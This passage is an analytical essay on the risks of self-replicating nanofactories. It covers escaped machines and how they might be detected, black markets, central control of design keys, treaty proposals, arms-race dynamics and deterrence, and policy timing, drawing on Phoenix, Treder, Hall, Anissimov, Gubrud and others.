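A single unrestricted nanofactory could undo any of these limits. Phoenix and Treder warned that anyone who managed to build unapproved products could make an unrestricted factory and distribute copies of it. If every copy kept copying itself, there would be 200 million in eighteen days at a fifteen-hour doubling time, or in 2.3 years at a thirty-day doubling time.

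Jacobstein uses this problem to argue against relying on prohibition, since a ban that is 99.99% effective could still fail because of the 0.01% who evade it. If 0.01% of 200 million licensed machines escaped control, those 20,000 machines would multiply to 200 million in eight days at the faster rate, or thirteen months at the slower one.

Distributing restricted machines widely would give people more chances to break the restrictions. Suppose the chance that somebody turns a given machine into an unrestricted factory is one in a billion each year. With 200 million machines, the chance of this happening at least once is 18% in the first year and 86% over ten years. Phoenix and Treder thought engineers could make the controls "virtually unbreakable", but with this many machines even that might not be enough. The central library would be another weak point, since one stolen signing key could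 unlock every machine.

However, an escaped machine could not easily copy itself both quickly and unnoticed. At full speed, one of Phoenix's factories would use enough electricity and give off enough heat for a grid operator or a thermal camera to notice it. Running it at two kilowatts would make it harder to notice, but each copy would then take seven weeks, and reaching 200 million copies would take nearly four years.

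A secret workshop with a one-megawatt supply could make only about ten copies a day, however many machines it had, so filling a building with machines would not avoid this delay. To keep production growing exponentially, the owners would need more and more sites and trusted people. Solar power would not help them hide, because even on Phoenix's optimistic figures a factory at full speed needs about 2,000 square metres of collectors.

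Feedstock would be a weaker sign of copying, because each copy needs only about 10 kg of acetylene or a little more propane, which would be easy to buy without attracting attention. If the machine also needed an artificial vitamin, its owners could make only as many copies as they had stolen doses for, unless they learned to make the vitamin.

How fast the authorities would have to find the machines depends on the copying time. Let *T* be the doubling time if nobody finds any machines, and *D* the average time before the authorities find and destroy one. The population then grows at a rate of

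ln(2)/T − 1/D

The number of machines shrinks if *D* is less than about 1.44 × *T*. With a fifteen-hour doubling time, the authorities would have to find the average machine within 22 hours. With a doubling time of thirty days they would have 43 days, and with seven weeks they would have about ten weeks. If they took twice as long as these limits, growth would continue at half its normal speed, so machines with a thirty-day doubling time would take 4.5 years to reach 200 million instead of 2.3.

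Luck would matter most at the start. If copying and discovery both happen at random, and discovery takes twice as long as the limit above, a single escaped machine has a 50% chance of leaving no surviving descendants. With ten separate escapes, the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in a thousand. Preventing the first few escapes would therefore be worth heavy spending, even if the authorities could never find every machine later.

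If each machine kept a record of what it had made, investigators who found one machine could trace its copies. But somebody able to remove the copying limit could probably also turn off the record-keeping.

These obstacles apply to people who have to hide. A government that wanted the machines could run them from a power station, and one gigawatt would be enough for about 10,000 copies a day. Restrictions could therefore slow a criminal network by years but would barely slow a country that rejected them.

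### Black markets and surveillance

Treder (2005), in *A Time to Prepare*, warned that abusive restrictions could create a black market that would be "almost impossible to stop", because small nanofactories would be easy to smuggle. Attempts to prevent unauthorised use could also lead to constant, intrusive surveillance. Nanotechnology Now's *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing* describes how the two problems could make each other worse. Tight restrictions would create demand for illegal machines, criminals would get them too, and governments would respond with more repression.

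The detection arithmetic partly supports the fear of surveillance. Investigators might have to monitor electricity use and gas purchases in ordinary homes to find the average hidden machine within ten weeks, and they would need nearly continuous inspection to find it within 22 hours. Treder and Phoenix said in Cascio's interview *Revolution in a Box* (2006) that preventing private innovation by banning private ownership of nanofactories would require rigorous worldwide enforcement, which was "likely impossible, and certainly oppressive".

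Phoenix and Treder proposed to counter the black market by making legal machines so good and so easy to get that few people would want an illegal one. They thought that withholding the technology would "virtually guarantee" an uncontrollable black market, and that a second, independent development project would be easier and more dangerous than the first. Their proposal would work well for people who want cheap shoes or computers, but it does nothing about those who want weapons, which the approved library will never offer.

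Treder and Phoenix seem to have become less confident in technical controls over time. In the 2006 interview, Jamais Cascio, a futurist, pointed out that copy protection stops ordinary people from duplicating films but not the pirates who sell thousands of copies. They replied that it was too early to dismiss all regulation from above, but that there would be "no simple solutions" and people would need other approaches as well.

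### Who holds the keys

Central control would give somebody the power to decide what everyone else could make. Treder and Phoenix thought even a completely closed system under a worldwide dictator would not be safe, because nobody could count on the people in charge to act sensibly. They saw a substantial danger of disastrous abuse even if only a thousand people or groups had access, and were not certain the danger would be much greater with a million or even a billion.

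Wider access could be as safe as restricting access to a small group only if the small group were much more likely to abuse its power, or if the extra holders built defences that stopped most attacks. If every holder had the same one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, a thousand holders would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one in a year, while a million would cause about a hundred a year.

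Treder and Phoenix expected open development to produce defences. They thought a completely closed system would probably prevent some dangers, such as hobbyists building gray goo. But if governments outlawed open development and illegal nanofactories were available anyway, criminals would have the technology and fewer people would be working on protection. In that case, they argued, legalising open development would add little danger. This argument depends on how well a ban would work, because closed development would still have a large safety advantage if the authorities could keep illegal machines rare.

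Freitas's *Molecular Manufacturing* argues that a ban on research would fail, and would mainly hold back the responsible groups that would otherwise develop defences. Freitas quotes the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who wrote that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and was later bombarded by German missiles. This example only weakly supports the argument, because a German state programme built those missiles, and a ban on private experiments would not have stopped the British government from running its own programme.

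Freitas preferred to regulate each use according to its risk, as governments already do with aircraft. Anyone can fly a kite, civilian planes need certificates, and only approved governments can buy fighter jets. This is harder with nanofactories because a general-purpose machine that can build a chair might also be able to build a weapon. Allowing only approved designs would be one way to separate the two, but it would also bring back the central authority.

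### What restriction would cost the poor

Anissimov thought that restricting nanotechnology would have a "horrible negative effect" on many of the world's poorest people, who would gain most from very cheap goods. Treder and Phoenix warned that millions of people could die needlessly because of military secrecy, unnecessary safety rules or intellectual property law, as has happened when legal restrictions made lifesaving medicines scarce.

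How much the poor would lose depends on which restriction governments chose. Phoenix and Treder's approved library could include water filters, housing and medical equipment at no charge, and poor countries could copy the restricted factories without limit. If only licensed plants could make nanofactories, the poor might have to wait years for a machine or pay far more than it cost to make. They could still benefit if the plants' owners chose to sell cheap goods.

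Although Anissimov forecast a flood of nanofactories, he hoped it would be prevented and supported strict control. He wanted a central authority to authenticate every product design, with global rules and no exceptions for rogue states, because he thought even a one in a hundred chance of extinction would put an enormous number of future lives at risk. He also thought that releasing the technology slowly, or starting with less capable versions, might help humanity adjust.

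### Who would have to agree

If only one organisation could build nanofactories, it could restrict copying without anyone else's cooperation. Each additional developer would make this harder, because buyers who wanted to copy their machines would need only one permissive supplier. If ten developers each had a 90% chance of keeping their copying limits in place, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 35%.

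Developers with working fabricators, and the governments able to police them, would therefore have to agree to the restrictions. If the machines needed a rare vitamin, its manufacturers would have to agree too. The number of developers would probably grow with time, so an agreement would be easiest to reach before the first factory was finished. But many governments might still doubt then that the technology would work.

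The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt proposed a treaty that would give governments a financial reason to join. It would create an organisation called IntelRep with the exclusive worldwide right to produce self-replicating machines. IntelRep would pay for itself by selling the machines' products to its members for resale. Every country that signed would receive a small share in IntelRep and could buy more, and a country like the United States might buy 20% to 30%. In return, members would let IntelRep monitor companies on their territory. They would also have to prosecute anyone who broke its monopoly and screen customers for signs of misuse.

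This would appeal to small countries, which might otherwise get no nanofactories for years. A large country close to building its own would have less reason to accept a quarter of the profits when it could keep all of them, along with the military advantage. Treder and Phoenix also wanted to keep any one country, bloc or company from having a monopoly. IntelRep would spread ownership across many countries, but a few large shareholders might still control it.

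Jacobstein notes that treaty limits on nuclear weapons have been partly effective, helped by the scarcity of the materials, but that the biological weapons treaty was massively violated from the start. Molecular manufacturing is more like chemistry as a whole than like a chemical weapon, so existing arms treaties might not cover it, and adding the whole technology to them could block its peaceful uses. Countries that followed overly strict rules would fall behind those that didn't.

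Nanotechnology could provide better sensors, which might make verification easier. But Jacobstein expects this mainly when the inspectors have more advanced technology than the countries they inspect. This is another reason to reach an agreement while one group is ahead. If the first developer had a two-year lead and its licensed plants made 100,000 restricted nanofactories a day, it could distribute 73 million before a rival had one to sell. The rival would then find fewer customers for an unrestricted machine, although a government that wanted weapons would still have reason to build its own.

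## Why would the speed matter for catastrophic risk?

A government could arm itself with nanofactories that never left its own territory. A military disaster would therefore require fast copying and somebody willing to misuse it, but not the mass spread of household machines that Anissimov describes. "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might," Treder said in *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, which announced Phoenix's 2003 design.

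KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003) reports that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed eleven risks that year. Speed matters most for four dangers: states could build up arms very quickly, the first owner could gain a decisive lead, many groups could acquire dangerous capacity at once, and economies could change faster than institutions could respond. Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, call the time to reach "exponential distribution" a major variable in assessing the risks.

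### Which dangers need nanofactories to spread?

An arms build-up or a decisive lead needs only one nanofactory owner, with a private site and enough power. The lead would shrink if other countries got nanofactories too.

Hall expected early nanofactories to be feeble. But in *Nanotechnology* (2024), a primer for policymakers, Hall estimates that the owner of mature ones could match all of today's armies, navies and air forces "within a few weeks". In one example, a system of nanofactories, robots and supplies doubles every four hours and produces a billion robots in a week. Growing a billionfold takes about thirty doublings, or five days, which leaves two days for delays.

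The estimate depends heavily on how much energy it takes to make each kilogram of equipment. Suppose the new equipment weighed ten million tonnes and the owner could spare 100 gigawatts. Making it would take almost three years at Phoenix's 250 kWh per kilogram, including cooling, but only four days at the roughly one kWh per kilogram that Hall assumes. Stronger materials would also reduce the weight. A build-up lasting weeks is therefore plausible for the mature machines Hall describes, but much less so for Phoenix's.

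Hall warns that a fairly small group could gain the military power of a great nation, and that there are many more such groups than superpowers. For many of them to become dangerous at once, unrestricted machines would have to spread widely. Energy would also limit what each group could make. At Phoenix's energy figure, a hidden workshop with a one-megawatt supply could make about 96 kg of products a day, far too little to match an army. This is only partly reassuring, because even a small weight of products could do great harm.

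A few large plants could supply enough cheap goods to disrupt the economy, so a ban on home copying would do little to protect factory workers' jobs.

Copying ability alone is therefore a weak guide to how dangerous a machine is. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* calls self-replication "a poor criterion" for judging either runaway growth or the chance that somebody hijacks a machine. A fast weapons factory that could not copy itself might be more dangerous than a slow nanofactory that could.

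### Does a small lead become a large one?

Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, argued that a country could not safely lose any time once a hostile rival had started an exponential build-up. Each generation of copying it missed would put it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. Gubrud thought a ratio of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike.

The table shows how many times the follower's capacity the leader would have if both kept doubling at the same rate.

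| Doubling time | One-week lead | One-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hours, with unlimited grid power | 2,400 | growth hits limits first | growth hits limits first |
| 4 days, with Phoenix's solar collectors | 3.4 | 180 | growth hits limits first |
| 47 days, with heavier collectors | 1.1 | 1.6 | 220 |
| 1 year | 1.01 | 1.06 | 2 |

A small lead in time becomes a large lead in capacity, but only if the doubling time is much shorter than the lead. The advantage also fades once growth stops. Suppose two countries have reached the same power limit and make weapons at the same steady rate, but one started making them a week earlier. When the follower has been producing for one day, the leader has eight times as many weapons. The ratio falls to three to one after three and a half days and to 1.25 to one after four weeks. A follower with twice as much power would catch up after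 a week of production.

The leader's advantage would therefore be temporary, which would give the leader a reason to attack early. With a one-year lead, the leader-to-follower ratio would stay above three to one for the follower's first six months of production.

Gubrud nevertheless doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead. A lead of even a few years would be very expensive, so countries with smaller budgets might not be far behind. Nuclear weapons would keep deterring attacks until nanotechnology was very advanced, and a democracy would probably be unwilling to start an unprovoked war. But Gubrud thought the fear of a decisive lead would be enough to start an arms race.

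Two countries with equally good nanofactories could still fall into this trap, because either might start arming first. If one noticed the other's build-up two days late, it would be about nine times behind at a fifteen-hour doubling time. Gubrud considered replication times as short as fifteen minutes. At that speed, a one-hour delay would leave it sixteen times behind, although both sides would run out of materials or energy within hours.

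### Would deterrence still work?

*War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2005) argues that trade and the threat of mutual nuclear destruction have prevented a third world war. Local production would weaken the safeguard of trade by giving countries less reason to stay on good terms. Nuclear deterrence would also weaken, because nobody could tell how many weapons a neighbour might soon have. A nuclear programme needs large, visible industries, whereas a nanofactory could switch from civilian goods to weapons overnight.

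Gubrud distinguished between arms races, which are unstable if building faster than a rival brings a significant advantage, and crises, which are unstable if moving first brings one. Nanofactories could cause both kinds of instability. Even shelters could be destabilising, because a country that could protect its whole population within days might seem to be preparing for a war it expected to survive.

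Phoenix told GiveWell in 2014 that a country might attack a rival's technology base, or impose intrusive surveillance on it, to stop it from getting nanofactories. The motive would be strongest just before the rival's first machine worked. Faster copying makes either response more likely, because waiting to see what the rival does with its first few machines would be more dangerous.

But arms races are not inevitable. Umbrello and Baum (2018) point out in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that only ten of some 200 nations have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those entered an open-ended arms race. They also expect most states to want precise weapons that cause less unintended damage. If nanofactories made such weapons cheap, nuclear states might be more willing to disarm.

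This record is encouraging, but it comes from weapons that take years to build in large numbers. A state that chose not to match a rival's nuclear programme could change its mind later without falling a thousandfold behind. Umbrello and Baum add that biological and chemical weapons are cheaper than nuclear weapons but caused no comparable arms race, though violations of the biological weapons treaty weaken that example.

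### Is a year long enough to make policy?

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought governments would have to settle their policies before the first nanofactory existed. Phoenix's 2003 essay *Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning* says that a working factory and its products might follow the first assembler "in well under a year", while an international body to administer the technology might take more than a decade to design, fund and create. The center told Nanotechnology Now that there would be no time to react, and IEET's *Turn on the Nanotech High Beams* warns that the technology could develop too fast for "reactive policy".

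If institutions need ten years, even gradual diffusion could be too fast for them. At a doubling time of three months, one machine becomes 200 million in seven years. The amount of warning before the first factory would then matter more than whether copying takes fifteen hours or fifteen days.

There would probably be some warning. The experts GiveWell interviewed for its 2015 review thought a sudden jump in dangerous capability was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless a secret project produced it. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was. Governments can also act quickly in an emergency, as they did by closing borders in early 2020, though closing a border is much simpler than agreeing on a treaty with inspections.

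The economic danger would develop more slowly than the military one. Treder feared for the $700 billion steel industry and the $150 billion semiconductor industry, among others. With 100 gigawatts, Phoenix's factories could make about 3.5 million tonnes of goods a year, while the world makes nearly two billion tonnes of steel. Even if the new material were fifty times as strong for its weight, those goods could replace only about a tenth of the steel. Chips weigh so little that power would hardly limit their production, so the semiconductor industry could collapse long before the steel industry did. Ordinary delays in adopting new products would slow the disruption further.

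### Hall's replies

Hall gave three answers to Anissimov's fears in the Foresight Institute post that opened the exchange. One was that the governments of the major powers, which already have nuclear weapons, would probably get advanced nanofactories first. Hall argued that they would have "no real reason" to upset the existing order, and that nanotechnology would make it easier for them to watch for challengers.

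Gubrud's expectation that the most technologically advanced countries would lead the race supports the first part. The second part assumes that states start wars because they are dissatisfied, but the years between the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 suggest that fear can also bring states close to war. Both superpowers had a great deal to lose, but each feared what the other might do. Gubrud notes that the United States remained prepared to strike first for much of this period, and that a few accidents or bad decisions in 1962 could have led to nuclear war.

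The leading states might also not be the only ones with the technology for long. In 2003, Phoenix thought a development programme might cost billions of dollars, but that a decade later it might cost $100 million, which many companies and countries could afford. That forecast was far too optimistic, but if costs do eventually fall like this, Hall's reply is persuasive only for the first few years.

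Hall next argued that defences would develop alongside weapons. He expected nanocomputers to be among the earliest products, so defensive machines would have AI and an attacker's device would meet "smart nano-cops". Umbrello and Baum likewise expect better sensors to make small arsenals easier to find, and better countermeasures to limit the damage.

Phoenix told GiveWell that attacking would be much easier than defending, because the possible weapons would be so varied and numerous. Fast copying helps both sides make equipment they have already designed. But an attacker can choose one design and one target, while a defender may have to recognise an unfamiliar weapon, design a response and deploy it everywhere. If the response takes a month to design, a factory that can make a million copies overnight doesn't shorten that month. Hall's answer therefore works well if weapons improve over decades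 and defenders can study each generation, but it is much weaker in a hard take-off.

The last answer was that early nanofactories could not build anything like the "conquer-the-world whizbangs" that worried Anissimov. This is probably true of the unreliable, single-material machines that Hall had in mind. That limit would reduce the danger during those decades but not remove it, and Hall accepts this in the 2024 primer, where he expects mature machines to transform warfare. A shortage of designs might not protect the world either. Phoenix pointed out to GiveWell that a secret government programme could prepare its designs in advance and use them as soon as the hardware worked.

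In another Foresight Institute post, Hall called home nanofactories "a non-problem", arguing that terrorists skilled enough to misuse one could already use biology, which also replicates, and that a machine able to make any regulated substance would need many licences under existing law. AI built into each machine could screen what its owner asked for. These are good reasons to doubt that home users would be the main danger, but they don't apply to governments. Hall accepted that research laboratories could be a threat and would need safeguards at least as strong as those in biotechnology.

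### Prompt development or strict control

The Foresight Institute holds that "prompt development of capabilities by a responsible mainstream" is the best defence, because otherwise somebody else will inevitably develop them. It also regards unjustified alarmism as harmful, because alarmists gain publicity but slow useful research, which leaves most people in needless poverty and disease. The institute draws a comparison with the printing press, which led to religious wars in Europe but was still worth having. The religious authorities of the time might have given it up if they had been able to act on their fears.

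The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was far more worried but reached a similar conclusion. In Cascio's interview, Treder and Phoenix favoured rapid, responsible development "not because we believe it is safe, but because we believe it is risky". One of the center's fictional scenarios, *Presidential Commission on Molecular Manufacturing Analysis*, describes an official inquiry into a nanotechnology crisis. The inquiry puts most of the blame on a decade without serious policy analysis and finds that a five-year halt in government-funded research made the other problems worse.

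Developing nanofactories early makes it less likely that a reckless group gets there first, but it could also start a race. To avoid one, rivals would have to believe that the leader was responsible, and each country would probably consider itself the responsible one. By 2014, Phoenix had changed his mind about the safest route. He told GiveWell that gradual, open work by hobbyists and academics would be safer than a government crash programme, because it would have no military component and make a large national lead less likely. The trade-off is wider access to the technology in return for a smaller risk of war between states.

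Anissimov, by contrast, found it remarkable that anyone thought humanity could manage universal self-replicating machines without "a near-certain likelihood of disaster", in a passage that Hall quoted. He considered nanofactories thousands of times more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so he proposed that a central authority approve every design. But in *More Dangers from Molecular Nanotechnology*, Anissimov (2004) doubted that restrictions would hold for long against people with enhanced intelligence, and concluded that only a benevolent superintelligence could manage the dangers.

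Hall thought this conclusion was a wild leap. He replied that the US government already acted as a dominant power and would not give up its position without a struggle. Treder and Phoenix's objection to closed systems also applies to strict control, because an authority able to police every nanofactory would itself be a single owner with exponential capacity.

### Weighing benefits against harms

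Umbrello and Baum tried to estimate the overall effect by adding up the value of the technology in each area it would touch:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

*V* is the total value, *G* is material wealth, *ε* the environment, *M* military affairs, *Σ* other surveillance, *A* artificial intelligence, *S* space travel and *X* everything else. They judged whether each term was likely to be positive or negative, but didn't put numbers on the terms because each was too uncertain.

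Umbrello and Baum expected a modest benefit from greater wealth, since extra goods matter less to people who already have plenty. The environmental benefit could be very large, because cheap solar power and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might largely solve climate change. Militarily, the gains from nuclear disarmament might cancel out the harm from rogue groups, though they tentatively expected a net benefit. They judged the effect on AI to be negative, because faster computers could leave people less time to make a rapidly improving AI safe. The effect on surveillance could be good or bad. Overall, they thought the technology would probably do more good than harm, but drew no definite conclusion.

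The equation has no term for speed, but speed could change several of its other terms. Removing carbon dioxide would take years, while a dangerous build-up of arms might take weeks, so a war could come before most of the benefits. Umbrello and Baum acknowledge that the equation leaves out interactions between areas. For example, a large enough war would destroy much of the wealth and environmental progress counted as gains in other terms. Their cautious optimism is easier to accept if nanofactories spread gradually than if there is a hard take-off.

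GiveWell's deliberately brief review for Open Philanthropy was more reserved. It concluded that the technology would probably make new weapons much easier to develop and mass-produce, but did not yet pose a significant risk. The reviewers were very unsure whether faster progress would be good, and suggested that policy research might have little effect until scientists agreed on whether the technology was feasible. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gives the same assessment in *Atomically precise manufacturing*.

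Others would start sooner. Hall thinks mature nanofactories need at least two or three decades of focused, well-funded research, but calls for serious policy discussions now. Hall wants strong regulation of machines that could reproduce in nature, but warns that holding back well-intentioned developers could strengthen malicious ones. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, written for the effective altruism movement, very tentatively suggests having two or three people spend at least half their time on this research within three years. An effort that small would cost little, and could give governments more time to prepare if nanofactories prove possible.
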